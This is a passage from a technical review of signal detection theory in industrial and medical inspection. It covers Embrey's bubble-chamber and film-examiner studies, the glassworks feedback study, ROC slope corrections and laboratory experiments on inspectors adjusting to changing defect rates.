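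The slopes, however, were too shallow for the equal-variance model. The average ratio of the two spreads was 1.36, so the evidence from frames with an event varied about a third more than the evidence from frames without one. (Embrey calls this a ratio of variances, but he took it from the reciprocal of the slope, which makes it a ratio of standard deviations.)

He had expected equal spreads because experienced scanners should know what both kinds of frame look like. Afterwards he suggested that events vary a great deal in appearance, more than the glass faults that another study had fitted with the equal-variance model. He also suggested that the scanners made too few false alarms to give a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, F. Random error in F spreads the points horizontally and can flatten the line even when the true spreads are equal.

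The numbers of frames were certainly small. At seven to ten seconds a frame, a scanner would have examined perhaps 75 frames in ten minutes, containing about 15 events. Six points measured this roughly would seldom rule out a straight line. Averaging 21 slopes reduces random error, but not an error that flattens every line, so the figure of 1.36 may be too high. But slopes other than 1 are common elsewhere. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, reported that his collection of curves fit only one version of signal detection theory and none of the main threshold models.

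### How a stricter cut-off imitates better eyesight

Suppose that the evidence from good items has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from defective items has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. An inspector who rejects everything above 0.5 catches 83% of the defects and rejects 31% of the good items. A supervisor complains about the waste, and the inspector moves the cut-off to 2. The inspector now catches 50% of the defects and rejects 2.3% of the good items. The inspector's eyesight and knowledge haven't changed, but the standard formula gives a d' of 1.44 before the complaint and 2.00 after it.

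This happens because the cut-off no longer cancels. With the cut-off at k, z(F) is still −k, but z(H) is now (2 − k)/1.6, so the computed d', z(H) − z(F), is 1.25 + 0.375k. It rises as the cut-off gets stricter.

| Cut-off | F | H | d' by the standard formula | A' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 89% | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 83% | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 16% | 73% | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 62% | 1.81 | 0.87 |
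| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.86 |

(The last column holds an index that supposedly avoids the problem; more on it below.)

This problem affects any test of whether payoffs and defect rates leave sensitivity unchanged. An experimenter who raised the penalty for false alarms would see d' go up, and might conclude that the money had made the inspectors more sensitive. Embrey cites an example from Theodor (1972) in which d' changes in the opposite direction. One person's d' seems to fall from 1.5 to 1.0 to 0.5 over three conditions, yet all three results lie on a single ROC curve if the signal's spread is twice that of the noise. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates per condition is not enough to tell whether the person's sensitivity fell or only their criterion shifted.

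Beta also needs correcting, by multiplying the usual value by the slope of the z-ROC. At the cut-off of 2, the usual formula gives 7.4, but the true likelihood ratio is 4.6. Because the defective curve is wider, it lies above the good curve at both ends, and the two curves cross twice, here at 1.12 and −3.68. Strictly, an ideal inspector should therefore also reject items that look far too good, those below −3.68. Only about one defective item in 5,000 falls there, so an inspector can ignore the second crossing.

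### Getting several points from one inspector

In the example, the z-ROC is the line z(H) = 1.25 + 0.625 z(F). Its slope, 1/1.6, is the ratio of the spreads. Drawing the line requires several points, but an inspector who keeps a steady cut-off supplies only one.

Confidence ratings solve this because six categories give five cut-offs. The analyst first counts only the "certainly defective" items as rejections, which gives the pair of rates for the strictest cut-off. The analyst then adds the "probably defective" items to get the next pair, and so on until only the "certainly good" items count as accepted. An inspector whose five boundaries lay at the five cut-offs in the table would produce all five rows in one session.

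In their 1975 experiment on advance information, Zunzanyika and Drury had inspectors sort items into four boxes, from "definitely accept" to "definitely reject". They calculated d' at each of the three boundaries and found no significant differences, which they took as support for the theory. Comparing the three values is a rough test of equal spreads, since unequal spreads would make d' change from one boundary to the next, as it does in the table. Embrey regrets that they did not draw the ROC curve, which would have given the slope directly.

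Once the slope is known, several indices can replace d'. They differ in the unit they use for the distance between the curves.

- Δm is the distance in standard deviations of the good curve. In the example it is 2.00.
- d'e is twice the z-score of the hit rate at the point where the miss and false-alarm rates are equal. Here it is 1.54.
- dₐ divides the distance by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. Here it is 1.50.

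All three measures stay the same wherever the inspector puts the cut-off. Egan and Clarke, whom Embrey cites, preferred d'e because the slope of a person's z-ROC can change from session to session, and this affects Δm more than d'e. The point at which d'e is read also usually falls within the range of rates that people produce, so the analyst need not extend the line beyond the data.

The area under the ROC curve can be measured without assuming normal distributions. Wixted calls it largely model-free and often more robust than d' for applied work. An analyst can join the plotted points with straight lines and add up the area beneath them. For the five points in the table, this gives 0.848, slightly below the true 0.855 because the straight lines run below the curve.

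Two inspectors can have the same area even though one is much more useful on a production line where false alarms must be rare. An inspector with equal spreads and a d' of 1.50 has the same area as the inspector in the example, but at a false-alarm rate of 2.3% would catch only 31% of the defects, while the inspector in the example would catch 50%.

These remedies assume that when people change their behaviour, they move a cut-off along fixed curves. Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2001) argue in *Misrepresentations of signal detection theory and a model-free approach* that this assumption is unsound. They cite experiments in which people told to expect more of one category seemed to perceive the images differently rather than shift their cut-off. If they are right, results collected at different defect rates do not belong on one ROC curve. Ratings collected from a single batch at least avoid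 mixing defect rates.

### What changed during the half-hour

In the bubble-chamber study, Embrey could correct beta because he had a slope for each group of six points. He could not correct the individual values of d' in the same way, so he compared conditions using the ordinary d' and a substitute, A'.

Neither index showed any effect of noise or of the number of prongs, though the scanners differed from one another. They took longer over two-pronged events, and Embrey suspects that they used the extra time to make up for a harder pattern. If so, a fixed time limit might have revealed a difference in d'. He advised the managers against pacing the work. The noise was 85 decibels, which is lower than the levels that usually affect people in such experiments, so the result provides little evidence about louder rooms.

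The scanners found more events in the last two periods than in the first, although research on long watches would suggest a decline. Five of the seven also tended to make more false alarms. The average corrected beta fell from 3.36 to 2.59 and then to 2.20. The scanners had become more willing to report events but no better at seeing them. The fall in beta was significant for only two of the seven, and a third scanner became significantly stricter.

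Embrey's explanation is that the scanners felt they were being judged. In daily work a second scanner searches each film again, and a more experienced "fine scanner" settles the differences, so a false alarm does almost no harm. During the test they may have behaved at first as if their decisions were final, and then relaxed. If so, any test session can misrepresent an inspector's usual criterion, at least for the first ten minutes.

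He also thought that the scanners had relaxed their criterion to almost exactly the right level. When he asked them what each outcome was worth, they valued passing an empty frame at 4 and finding an event at 10, and assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm and a further cost to a miss. He calculated an optimal beta of 2.2, but the formula he gives there subtracts the costs from the values, whereas the one in his second chapter adds them. Adding them gives 4 × (4 + 1)/10 = 2.0 if a miss costs nothing, and less if it costs anything. The scanners were therefore probably still too reluctant to report events at the end of the half-hour, and the close agreement he found is partly a result of how he did the arithmetic.

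The response times give the theory some independent support. If decisions near the cut-off take longest, a wrong "yes" should take longer than a correct "yes", and a wrong "no" longer than a correct "no". Where events are rare, "no" should also come faster than "yes". On average the scanners took 7.4 seconds to pass an empty frame, 10.2 to miss an event, 10.4 to find one and 12.3 to raise a false alarm, which is the predicted order. The times include the search as well as the decision, and Embrey could not separate the two.

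### Indices that claim to assume nothing

A' is popular because it needs only one pair of rates and no normal curves. A single point limits how large or small the area under an ROC curve passing through it could be, and A' is an estimate between those limits. When H is larger than F,

A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

In Embrey's bubble-chamber data, A' correlated at 0.92 with d'. This is only weak support for using A', because he compared it with the uncorrected d', which is flawed.

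In the table above, A' does better than d', but it still rises from 0.81 to 0.87 and then falls, while the true area stays at 0.855. A' can also mislead when the spreads are equal. Inspectors A and B, the imaginary pair with a d' of 2.49, have a true area of 0.96. An inspector on their curve with a neutral cut-off would score an A' of 0.94, and one strict enough to make only 0.5% false alarms would score 0.86. A' therefore makes the stricter inspector look less sensitive, which is the mistake signal detection theory was meant to prevent.

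Measures of bias have the same problem. Embrey compared the corrected log beta with z(F), which depends only on where the cut-off lies relative to the good curve. The two measures correlated at 0.74, but log beta showed shifts for scanners 2, 4 and 6, while z(F) showed shifts for scanners 5 and 6.

### Radiologists who disagreed

Doctors had a practical reason to care about the difference between skill and strictness. After the Second World War, researchers compared four X-ray techniques for tuberculosis screening to find the best one. According to Krupinski, they found instead that readers differed from one another, and from their own earlier readings, more than expected. This work led the radiologist Lee Lusted to bring ROC analysis into medicine in the 1960s. Lusted reports that signal detection theory then supplied performance criteria for radiologists' assistants and radiological systems.

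Embrey reports that Lusted's 1971 paper traced disagreements between radiologists to different criteria, not different sensitivities. Even if Inspectors A and B received identical impressions of every item, they would give different verdicts on 15% of the defective items and 15% of the good ones, because their criteria differ. To settle their disagreements, the radiologists would have to agree on how suspicious a shadow must look before they report it.

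The unequal-variance model fitted Lusted's curves very well, and he used d'e to compare ways of presenting the films. Paramedical staff were less sensitive than radiologists, and the spreads of their impressions of diseased and normal films differed more. Embrey guesses that they knew less about the signs of disease, so diseased films gave them more variable impressions. Sheft and colleagues (1970) had earlier found that X-ray technicians with five months' training performed indistinguishably from senior consultants, also measured by d'e. The two findings need not conflict, since the staff and their training differed, but Embrey notes that Lusted did not publish his data in detail.

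### Film examiners: two decisions, one record

In Embrey's other factory study, at the film manufacturer Ilford, the rates themselves were doubtful. Examiners watched test films on a cinema screen and marked defects on a moving tape. A defect often occupied a single frame and was visible for about 0.04 seconds. At the end, the examiner decided whether the film was good enough to sell.

Embrey proposed a two-stage model. The examiner first decides whether each speck is a defect or dust, then accepts or rejects the whole sample based on the accumulated defects and the film's general appearance. Each stage has its own criterion because false alarms have different consequences. An examiner who wrongly flags a speck can check the frame again under a magnifier, but wrongly rejecting a film holds up a whole batch. Sensitivity at the second stage depends on the first, because an examiner who misses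 most of the defects has poor evidence for judging the film, whatever the criterion.

Testing the model proved harder. In one experiment, eight examiners watched six films and marked only 49% of the defects, not counting coating bubbles, a very common type. There were so many bubbles that Embrey could not tell a false alarm from a mark meant for a nearby bubble, so he had no false-alarm rates. He then slipped four better-matched films into the normal work of three very experienced examiners. They marked 38% of the "fibres", defects caused by foreign matter on the film. One of them marked 18% of the fibres and wrongly called other defects fibres at a rate of 16%, which is hardly better than chance. The results did not form a line when plotted as z-scores.

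This is only weak evidence against signal detection theory. The examiners had to judge the film as a whole, and they normally used the tape as a reminder of roughly where the defects were. They may have seen an unmarked fibre and not bothered to record it. Embrey planned to test the second stage by having examiners rate whole films from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable, but pressure from sales and production postponed the experiment indefinitely.

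### Embrey's five conditions

From the earlier inspection studies, Embrey drew five conditions for applying the theory to inspectors.

1. The inspectors should be well practised. A beginner is still learning what good and defective items look like, so the curves themselves are moving.
2. The analyst should plot an ROC curve to check the assumptions before relying on d' or beta.
3. If the inspectors' criteria vary too little to define the curve, a separate experiment away from the line should produce a range of them, for instance by means of ratings.
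4. The analyst should fit a straight line to the z-scores, preferably by maximum likelihood.
5. Results from different inspectors should stay separate until each inspector's data have been shown to fit the model.

His bubble-chamber study meets most of these, although its range of criteria came from chance variation between sessions, not from ratings. The Ilford study shows that the recorded response must also be the decision the inspector actually made, a condition that comes before the other five.

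The fifth condition is also too lenient. Inspectors A and B both fit the equal-variance model perfectly, and each has a d' of 2.49. If they examine the same number of items, pooling their results gives a hit rate of 87.5%, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, and a d' of 2.30, which is lower than either inspector's.

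## A glassworks before and after faster feedback

Many factories keep records only for their inspectors as a group, so an analyst has to treat the inspectors together. Drury and Addison used group records from a glassworks where inspectors examined every colour television tube. Embrey calls their paper, *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), the best and most extensive application of signal detection theory to inspection he could find. The records came from ordinary production, and Drury and Addison checked that the theory fitted them before drawing conclusions from d' and beta.

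The inspectors sorted the tubes into good and faulty, and special examiners then re-inspected a sample of each kind. Partway through the study the factory moved these examiners to a point just after the inspectors, so that the inspectors heard about their mistakes much sooner. Embrey describes one set of figures per week, for twelve weeks up to and including the move and eleven weeks after it. (The paper's abstract mentions ten months of records, about twice as long as those 23 weeks.)

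### Three figures that factories already have

The factory knew what share of the tubes the inspectors accepted. The special examiners' samples also gave the share of rejected tubes that were good and the share of accepted tubes that were faulty. None of these figures is a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Nobody knew how many faulty tubes had arrived for inspection, as is usual outside a laboratory.

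P is the share of tubes accepted, x is the share of rejected tubes that were good, and y is the share of accepted tubes that were faulty. Every tube falls into one of four groups, with these shares of the total.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | (1 − x)(1 − P) | yP |
| Good | x(1 − P) | (1 − y)P |

The top row adds up to the defect rate, and dividing the rejected part of each row by the whole row gives H and F:

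defect rate = (1 − x)(1 − P) + yP

H = (1 − x)(1 − P) / [(1 − x)(1 − P) + yP]

F = x(1 − P) / [x(1 − P) + (1 − y)P]

Suppose the inspectors accept 80% of 1,000 tubes, 25% of the rejects are good, and 5% of the accepted tubes are faulty. The 200 rejects consist of 150 faulty tubes and 50 good ones, and the 800 accepted tubes consist of 40 faulty and 760 good. The total of 190 faulty tubes gives a defect rate of 19%. H is 150/190, or 79%, and F is 50/810, or 6%. The z-scores are 0.80 and −1.54, so d' is 2.34 and c is +0.37.

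The formulas weight each sample by the size of the pile it came from. If an analyst took 100 tubes from each pile, 75 of the rejected tubes and 5 of the accepted ones would be faulty. Without the weighting, the analyst would calculate a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. This mistake hardly changes d', but c becomes −0.36, so inspectors who are reluctant to reject tubes appear too quick to reject them.

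Even with the right formulas, H and d' depend heavily on y because the accepted pile is so large. If the examiners' sample showed 4% of accepted tubes faulty instead of 5%, H would be 82% and d' 2.48. At 6%, H would be 76% and d' 2.23. A sample of 200 accepted tubes would often be off by a percentage point. Embrey notes that the sample size varied, and so did the sampling error.

### Examiners who also make mistakes

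The formulas treat the special examiners' verdicts as correct. Embrey doubts that they were, since the examiners probably worked under the same pressures as the inspectors, such as customers whose requirements kept changing.

The examiners were also checking tubes that had already been sorted. In the worked example, 5% of the tubes in the accepted pile and 75% of those in the reject pile are faulty. *The Two-Inspector Problem*, a paper on how best to combine two inspectors, describes detection declining at each stage of re-inspection because fewer faults are left to find. The faults that the first inspector passed may also be fainter. So the examiners probably missed a larger share of the faulty tubes in the accepted pile than in the reject pile.

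Suppose the examiners recognised half of the faulty tubes in the accepted pile and nine-tenths of those in the reject pile, and never condemned a good tube. They would report that 2.5% of the accepted tubes were faulty and that 32.5% of the rejects were good. The formulas would then give a hit rate of 87%, a false-alarm rate of 8% and a d' of 2.56, which overstates the inspectors' sensitivity. If the examiners instead missed a fifth of the faulty tubes in both piles, the hit rate would still be right, but the false-alarm rate would come out at 9% and d' at only 2.12.

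An examiner error that stayed the same all year would matter less, because the main result compares two periods. But the factory moved the examiners at the same time as it sped up the feedback. If working beside the inspectors made the examiners readier to agree with the inspectors' decisions, the measured d' would have risen without any change in the inspection.

### The rise in d'

Drury and Addison plotted the weekly rates as z-scores and fitted separate straight lines to the weeks before and after the change. Neither slope differed significantly from 1, so they used the equal-variance model. In this model z(H) equals z(F) plus d', so a higher line means higher sensitivity at every cut-off. The line for the later weeks was significantly higher. According to the abstract, the percentage of missed faults fell by half.

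A more lenient cut-off can also halve the misses, but it increases false alarms. In the worked example, H would have to rise from 79% to about 89%. If the inspectors did this only by moving their cut-off, F would rise from 6% to about 14%. To keep F at 6%, they would have to raise d' from 2.34 to 2.79.

Embrey objects that Drury and Addison fitted the lines by least squares, which assumes that one of the two variables contains no error, although both H and F came from samples. He then partly withdraws the objection because the correlations, 0.803 and 0.802, were so high, but they are not high enough to settle the slope. With twelve points and a correlation of 0.80, a fitted slope of 1 has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. His own bubble-chamber scanners had a spread ratio of 1.36, or a slope of about 0.74, which the glassworks data could not have ruled out. Equal spreads are an acceptable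 working assumption here, but the fit does not establish them.

It is also unclear why d' rose, since hearing sooner that a tube was faulty does not improve eyesight. Embrey could only suppose that the examiners had taught the inspectors what the critical faults looked like. This is plausible, since the woman who rejected good steel hooks for a harmless blemish had a low d' because she lacked that kind of information. In the glassworks, d' measured how well the inspectors agreed with the examiners, so learning the examiners' standards would have raised it.

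Other explanations are possible because no group of inspectors kept working under the old arrangement. The inspectors had twelve more weeks of experience by then, and the tubes, the faults or the pace of work may have changed. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which speed traded off against accuracy in much the same way whatever the product. A slower line in the later weeks could therefore have raised d' by itself.

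Pooling may have contributed too. If feedback led Inspectors A and B to adopt the same cut-off, their pooled d' would rise from 2.30 to 2.49 without either becoming more sensitive. The slope of the z-ROC does not reveal this, because the pooled line still has a slope of 1 when the inspectors' cut-offs are normally distributed.

This could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Pooling alone could halve the misses in the worked example at a constant false-alarm rate only if the inspectors' cut-offs had a standard deviation of about 0.65 before the change and agreed perfectly afterwards. The cut-offs of A and B are each only 0.4 from their midpoint.

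An experiment by Haddara and Rahnev (2022), *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, makes both the practice and the pooling explanations harder to dismiss. They asked 518 people to judge whether a briefly shown grid held more Xs or more Os, and told about half of them after each answer whether they were right. Feedback did not raise d', even in the group that practised for seven days, but it made people's criteria more alike, which would raise a pooled d'. The comparison with the glassworks is loose, because being told "wrong" about a grid of letters teaches nothing new about what an X looks like, while an examiner can point out a fault in the glass to an inspector.

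### Did the cut-off follow the defect rate?

If the payoffs stay the same, a graph of the best beta against the odds that an item is good is a straight line through the origin. Drury and Addison found such a line for the weeks after the change but not before it. This was the first sign that inspectors at work could adjust their cut-off in line with the theory, since the wire inspectors' average betas had not even followed the right order.

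Random error in the examiners' samples probably did not create the line, even though beta and the odds are calculated from the same figures. In the worked example, beta is 2.4 and the odds are 4.3. If the sample overstated y at 6%, beta would rise to 2.5 and the odds would fall to 4.0. If it understated y at 4%, beta would fall to 2.1 and the odds would rise to 4.5. Errors in x also move the two in opposite directions. Such errors would scatter the points away from a rising line, which might be one reason no line appeared in the earlier weeks.

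Embrey discusses three accounts of what the feedback did.

The first is that it gave the inspectors a better idea of how many faulty tubes to expect. Their own reject pile is a poor guide, because inspectors with the rates in the worked example would reject about 10% of the tubes when 5% were faulty and 28% when 30% were faulty. A sixfold change in the defect rate would look to them like a threefold one. The examiners' results would correct that impression.

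The second is that the examiners supplied fixed standards for how serious each kind of error was. Before the change, the inspectors may have known the defect rate well enough but changed their minds from week to week about how serious each kind of error was, perhaps as customer complaints came and went. The multiplier would then have kept changing, so the points would not have fallen on one line.

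Drury and Addison proposed the third, that the inspectors tried to hold constant the share of faulty tubes among those they accepted. The factory judged them partly on this figure, and it affected relations with customers. The special examiners also reported it, so faster reports would have made it easier to control. An inspector could keep it steady by becoming stricter after a bad report and more lenient after a good one, without thinking about defect rates or payoffs.

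The next table shows how closely the third account resembles the first two. The table keeps d' at 2.34 and starts from the worked example, in which 19% of incoming tubes are faulty. Under the payoff rule, beta stays proportional to the odds of a good tube. Under the constant-outgoing rule, the inspectors choose the beta that leaves 5% of accepted tubes faulty. The last column shows the results if they never moved their cut-off.

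| Incoming tubes faulty | Odds of a good tube | Beta, payoff rule | Beta, constant-outgoing rule | Accepted tubes faulty, payoff rule | Accepted tubes faulty, fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 13 | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 19% | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 6.4% | 8.8% |

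Under both rules, inspectors become less willing to reject items when faults are rare, so both predict that inspectors will catch a smaller share of the faults when quality improves. Drury and Addison found this drop, which is common in inspection studies. It is evidence against a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't show which of the two rules the inspectors followed. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* places inspectors on a scale called lability, from 0 for someone whose error rates stay the same regardless of incoming quality to 1 for someone who adjusts fully as signal detection theory specifies. After the change, the glassworks inspectors were clearly nearer to 1 than to 0.

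The payoff rule gives a straight line through the origin and the constant-outgoing rule gives a curve that bends upwards, so in principle the graph of beta can separate them. The difference is large when 10% of the tubes are faulty, but between 15% and 25% sampling error could hide it. Embrey calculated that the weekly betas at the glassworks ran from 1.02 to 5.03. In the worked example, the defect rate would have to vary between about 10% and 35% to produce that range under the payoff rule, but only between 14% and 28% under the constant-outgoing rule. Embrey judged that the data also fitted the constant-outgoing rule reasonably well, and he did not choose between the two rules.

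He was surprised that the betas varied so much, because the job had not changed in any large, systematic way. He suspected that customers' standards had changed. If he is right, some of the variation in beta came from the payoffs, and the defect rate explains less of it than the straight line suggests.

Embrey adds that signal detection theory can account for the constant-outgoing rule by assuming that inspectors change their payoffs to keep the outgoing figure steady. In the table, the payoff fraction would have to be about 0.4 when 30% of the tubes are faulty and 1.4 when 10% are. This assumption considerably weakens the theory, because any series of betas will fit if the payoffs can change with them. The theory could fail the test only if someone established the payoffs independently.

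The rules lead to different results if the factory improves its process and the share of faulty tubes falls from 30% to 10%. When inspectors follow the payoff rule, the share of faulty tubes among those sent out falls from 6.4% to 3.5%. Inspectors who hold this outgoing figure at 5% miss almost half of the faulty tubes instead of about one in ten, and the customer sees no improvement. The factory still gains, because these inspectors reject about 1% of the good tubes instead of 14%. A manager who looked only at the outgoing figure would conclude that inspection was working as before.

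Weekly records are even less useful for telling the first account from the second. Once the inspectors know both the defect rate and the costs, their betas should fall on the same line whichever they had been missing. Before the change, inspectors who assumed a constant defect rate would produce a flat line and inspectors with changing standards would produce a scatter, but twelve points with this much sampling error could look like either.

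Zunzanyika and Drury's 1975 experiment on advance information and feedback included a control group, which the glassworks lacked. The batches contained 10, 20 or 30% defects. Only the informed inspectors' betas fell on a straight line when plotted against the odds. This matches the glassworks pattern and makes it less likely that practice alone produced it. However, sensitivity also changed significantly with the defect rate, and Embrey found the results too ambiguous to settle whether the theory applied.

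The informed inspectors did not receive the defect rate on its own, so the experiment also could not separate the effect of knowing the rate from that of steadier standards. A test that could do so would tell inspectors how many defects to expect, give them no feedback on individual decisions, and keep the payoffs fixed. Embrey studied changing defect rates in the laboratory, where he could control what people were told.

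## Defect rates that change: Embrey's laboratory experiments

Inspectors usually catch a smaller share of defects when defects become rarer. Harris reported this in 1968, as did Fox and Haslegrave in 1969, and the glassworks inspectors showed the same pattern. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* cites many studies in which both kinds of inspection error change with the quality of incoming items, although designers of sampling plans usually assume constant error rates. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) calls the similar decline over successive stages of re-inspection the "fault rate effect".

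Failing to adjust a cut-off can be just as harmful. Embrey mentions a product at the film manufacturer Ilford whose quality became unacceptable because the inspectors did not change their cut-offs when the defect rate changed.

### Two reasons for catching fewer defects

If both kinds of error matter equally, an inspector with Inspector C's sensitivity (a d' of 1.68) who uses the best cut-off would catch 51% of the defects in a batch with 20% defects, but only 18% in a batch with 5%. The false-alarm rate would also fall, from 4.8% to 0.5%. Inspectors whose attention had wandered because they rarely saw a defect could show the same fall in hits, but there would be no reason for their false alarms to fall so steeply. Someone who knows only the percentage of defects caught cannot tell these two cases apart.

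In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) had people watch for visual signals for 40 minutes, with a separate group for each of five signal probabilities: 2, 6, 18, 24 and 36%. Detections and false reports both rose with signal probability, and the analysis suggested that beta had changed but d' had not. Because each group saw only one probability, nobody carried over habits from another probability, but the experiment also could not show whether one person can adjust to a changing defect rate.

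### Noticing a change and acting on it

Embrey divided the inspector's problem into two steps, noticing that the defect rate has changed and then moving the cut-off to suit the new rate. A failure at either step leaves the cut-off in the wrong place.

Some inspectors get advance information about the likely defect rate. Ilford's film examiners received a card with the manufacturing history of each batch, and furnace operators in float-glass factories warned the inspectors downstream when defects were likely to increase. Others get feedback on their accuracy, usually late and incomplete. The rest have to infer the rate from the items, which is hard when the defects are faint, because inspectors can count only those they recognise. Embrey adds that people generally revise probability estimates less than the evidence warrants, so he expected an inspector's estimate to lag behind the true defect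 rate.

Sims had examined the first step in 1972, using printed pictures of circuit boards. People predicted whether each board would be defective before looking at it, then examined it and put it in an "accept" or "reject" basket. The batches had 2, 14 or 26% defects. People in such experiments tend to predict each event about as often as they think it occurs, even though they would be right most often by predicting "good" every time. Their predictions therefore give a rough estimate of the defect rate they expect.

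People's estimates of the defect rate differed significantly between the three true rates within 30 boards. The estimates were less extreme than the true rates, and people who had heard the rate in advance were no more accurate than those who had not. The final estimates were closer to the share of boards that people had rejected than to the share that were defective. This suggests that people learned the rate from their own decisions, including the wrong ones.

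Sims then told two people to expect 2% defects and raised the rate to 14% halfway through without telling them. One person's estimate reached the new rate within 60 boards, while the other's did not change significantly. Two people are too few to show which response is typical. Sims also published no hit or false-alarm rates, so the experiment cannot show whether either person's cut-off moved or one was better at seeing defects.

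### Experiment 4: a different rate in each session

Embrey needed a task with a known defect rate that let him count hits and false alarms. He projected nine black discs onto a screen in a dark room. On some trials a faint spot of light, representing the defect, appeared on the central disc. He set its brightness close to each subject's threshold. A shutter showed each stimulus for a quarter of a second, about as long as the eye stays on one point. Subjects always knew where to look, so the task left out the search that makes many real inspections difficult.

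The three subjects were final-year undergraduates who had each practised for at least 2,000 trials with a signal probability of 50%. After each stimulus they pressed one of six buttons, from "definitely non-signal" to "definitely signal". A correct answer earned 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how confident the subject was, and a wrong answer lost the same number. Each session had 500 trials in blocks of 100, with a three-minute break between blocks. In sessions with feedback, the subjects could read a printout after each block listing their hits, misses, false alarms, correct rejections and points.

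Each subject worked at signal probabilities of 50% and 10%, with and without feedback. Embrey told them beforehand either that the probability would be the same as in practice or that it would be "low", without giving a figure. Since the two kinds of error counted equally, the best beta is 1 at 50% and 9 at 10%. If his logarithms are natural, like those in the formula for beta given earlier, the average results compare with the best values as follows.

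| Signal probability | Best log beta | Log beta with feedback | Log beta without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.35 | 0.87 |

With feedback, the subjects became significantly stricter when signals were rare, moving about 55% of the distance that the theory recommends. Without feedback, they moved about 21% of the distance, and the difference was not significant. Knowing that the rate was "low" evidently did not help them enough, perhaps because they did not know how low. The subjects with feedback could work out the rate from the printout, by adding the hits and misses to get the number of signals in the block.

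Embrey did not compare his betas with the optimum, because a wide range of betas gives results almost as good as the best one. The inspector with unequal spreads from the earlier example (a defective curve centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 1.6) would make 93.3% correct decisions at the best beta of 9. With the betas implied by the table, the inspector would make 92.7% correct decisions with feedback (a beta of 3.9) and 91.4% without it (a beta of 2.4).

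His points system gave the subjects an even weaker reason to find the best cut-off. Pressing "definitely non-signal" on every trial at 10% would have earned 1,200 of the possible 1,500 points, and the cash bonus required only 750. The subjects scored far more points at 10% than at 50%. Embrey suspected that they were partly exploiting this, and most of them knew that they could. The scoring also rewarded overconfidence. A subject who was 70% sure of a signal would gain 1.2 points on average by pressing "definitely signal", 0.8 by pressing "probably" and 0.4 by pressing "possibly". In a few blocks the subjects used only the extreme buttons, so Embrey had only one data point and could not fit a curve.

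### How much the experiment says about sensitivity

None of Embrey's five sensitivity indices changed with signal probability or feedback. Signal detection theory predicts this, but an experiment on three people could easily have missed a real change. A session with a 10% signal probability contained only 50 signals, so a hit rate of 50% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Differences between the subjects add more uncertainty. With three people, the usual test requires an average difference of 4.3 times its standard error, so a drop of 0.5 in d' could have gone unnoticed.

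The same arithmetic supports the result for beta. With just three subjects, the effect of feedback on their response to rare signals could be significant only if it was much the same in all of them.

Beta also rose during the sessions, even when the signal probability stayed the same. Embrey had not expected this. The rise occurred at both signal probabilities, with or without feedback, and beta was significantly higher in the fourth and fifth blocks than in the first. Such a rise is typical of long watches, but these subjects had frequent breaks and did not complain of boredom. Embrey suggests that beta rose because they knew the experiments were about changing defect rates and were waiting for a change. Beta fell slightly in the last block, perhaps because they had decided that no change was coming.

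The response times only partly fit the theory. If decisions near the cut-off take longest, a stricter cut-off should speed up correct rejections and slow down false alarms. Correct rejections were faster at a 10% defect rate than at 50%, but false alarms were also faster, and that difference was highly significant. Embrey attributed this to the subjects falling into a rhythm of quick "non-signal" responses, which carried over to their other answers.

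### Experiment 5: a change in mid-session

In the next experiment, the same three subjects completed 200 trials with a signal probability of 50% and then, after only the usual break, 300 trials with a probability of 20%. This change raises the best beta from 1 to 4. In the first session, Embrey gave feedback but no warning of the change. In the two later sessions, he told the subjects that the probability would change at some point, and he gave feedback in only one of the two.

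Embrey tested whether log beta varied between blocks more than random error would explain. The F ratio in the table measures this, and chance would produce values near or below 1.

| Warning | Feedback | F ratio | Significant change in log beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.28 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 4.59 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 23.79 | Yes |

The subjects became stricter only when they had a warning, and they did so even without feedback. Embrey concluded that a warning matters more than feedback when the defect rate changes during a session.

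The unwarned subjects had plenty of evidence that the signal rate had fallen. The printout after the third block showed about 20 signals, compared with about 50 on earlier ones. A person who was told after each trial whether there had been a signal, and who was deciding only between rates of 50% and 20%, would need about 24 trials on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. The subjects either did not add up the signals or did not act on the total.

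They also had a reason to ignore the evidence, because Embrey told them before the unwarned session that the probability would be the same as in practice. A factory inspector who has simply heard nothing about a change has not been given this false assurance.

The order of the sessions makes the effect of the warning even harder to isolate. The unwarned session always came first, and afterwards Embrey told any subject who had missed the change that it had happened, so in the warned sessions the subjects knew from experience what kind of change to expect. He did not include a session with neither warning nor feedback, which would have shown whether subjects adjust from the signals alone.

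The experiment also tested only a fall in the defect rate. When Embrey first raised the question of changing rates, his example was a machine that develops a fault and suddenly produces more defects. An inspector who is slow to start rejecting items more readily after such a rise lets a growing number of defects through, whereas one who is slow to become more reluctant to reject items after a fall wastes good ones. Sims's second experiment tested a rise, but on only two people.

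### How a strict cut-off can make itself stricter

In the warned session without feedback, the subjects' criteria kept rising until the end, while feedback kept them fairly stable. Embrey suggests that the rise reinforced itself. An inspector with a higher criterion rejects fewer items. If the inspector judges the defect rate by the number of rejects, defects then seem rarer, and the inspector raises the criterion further.

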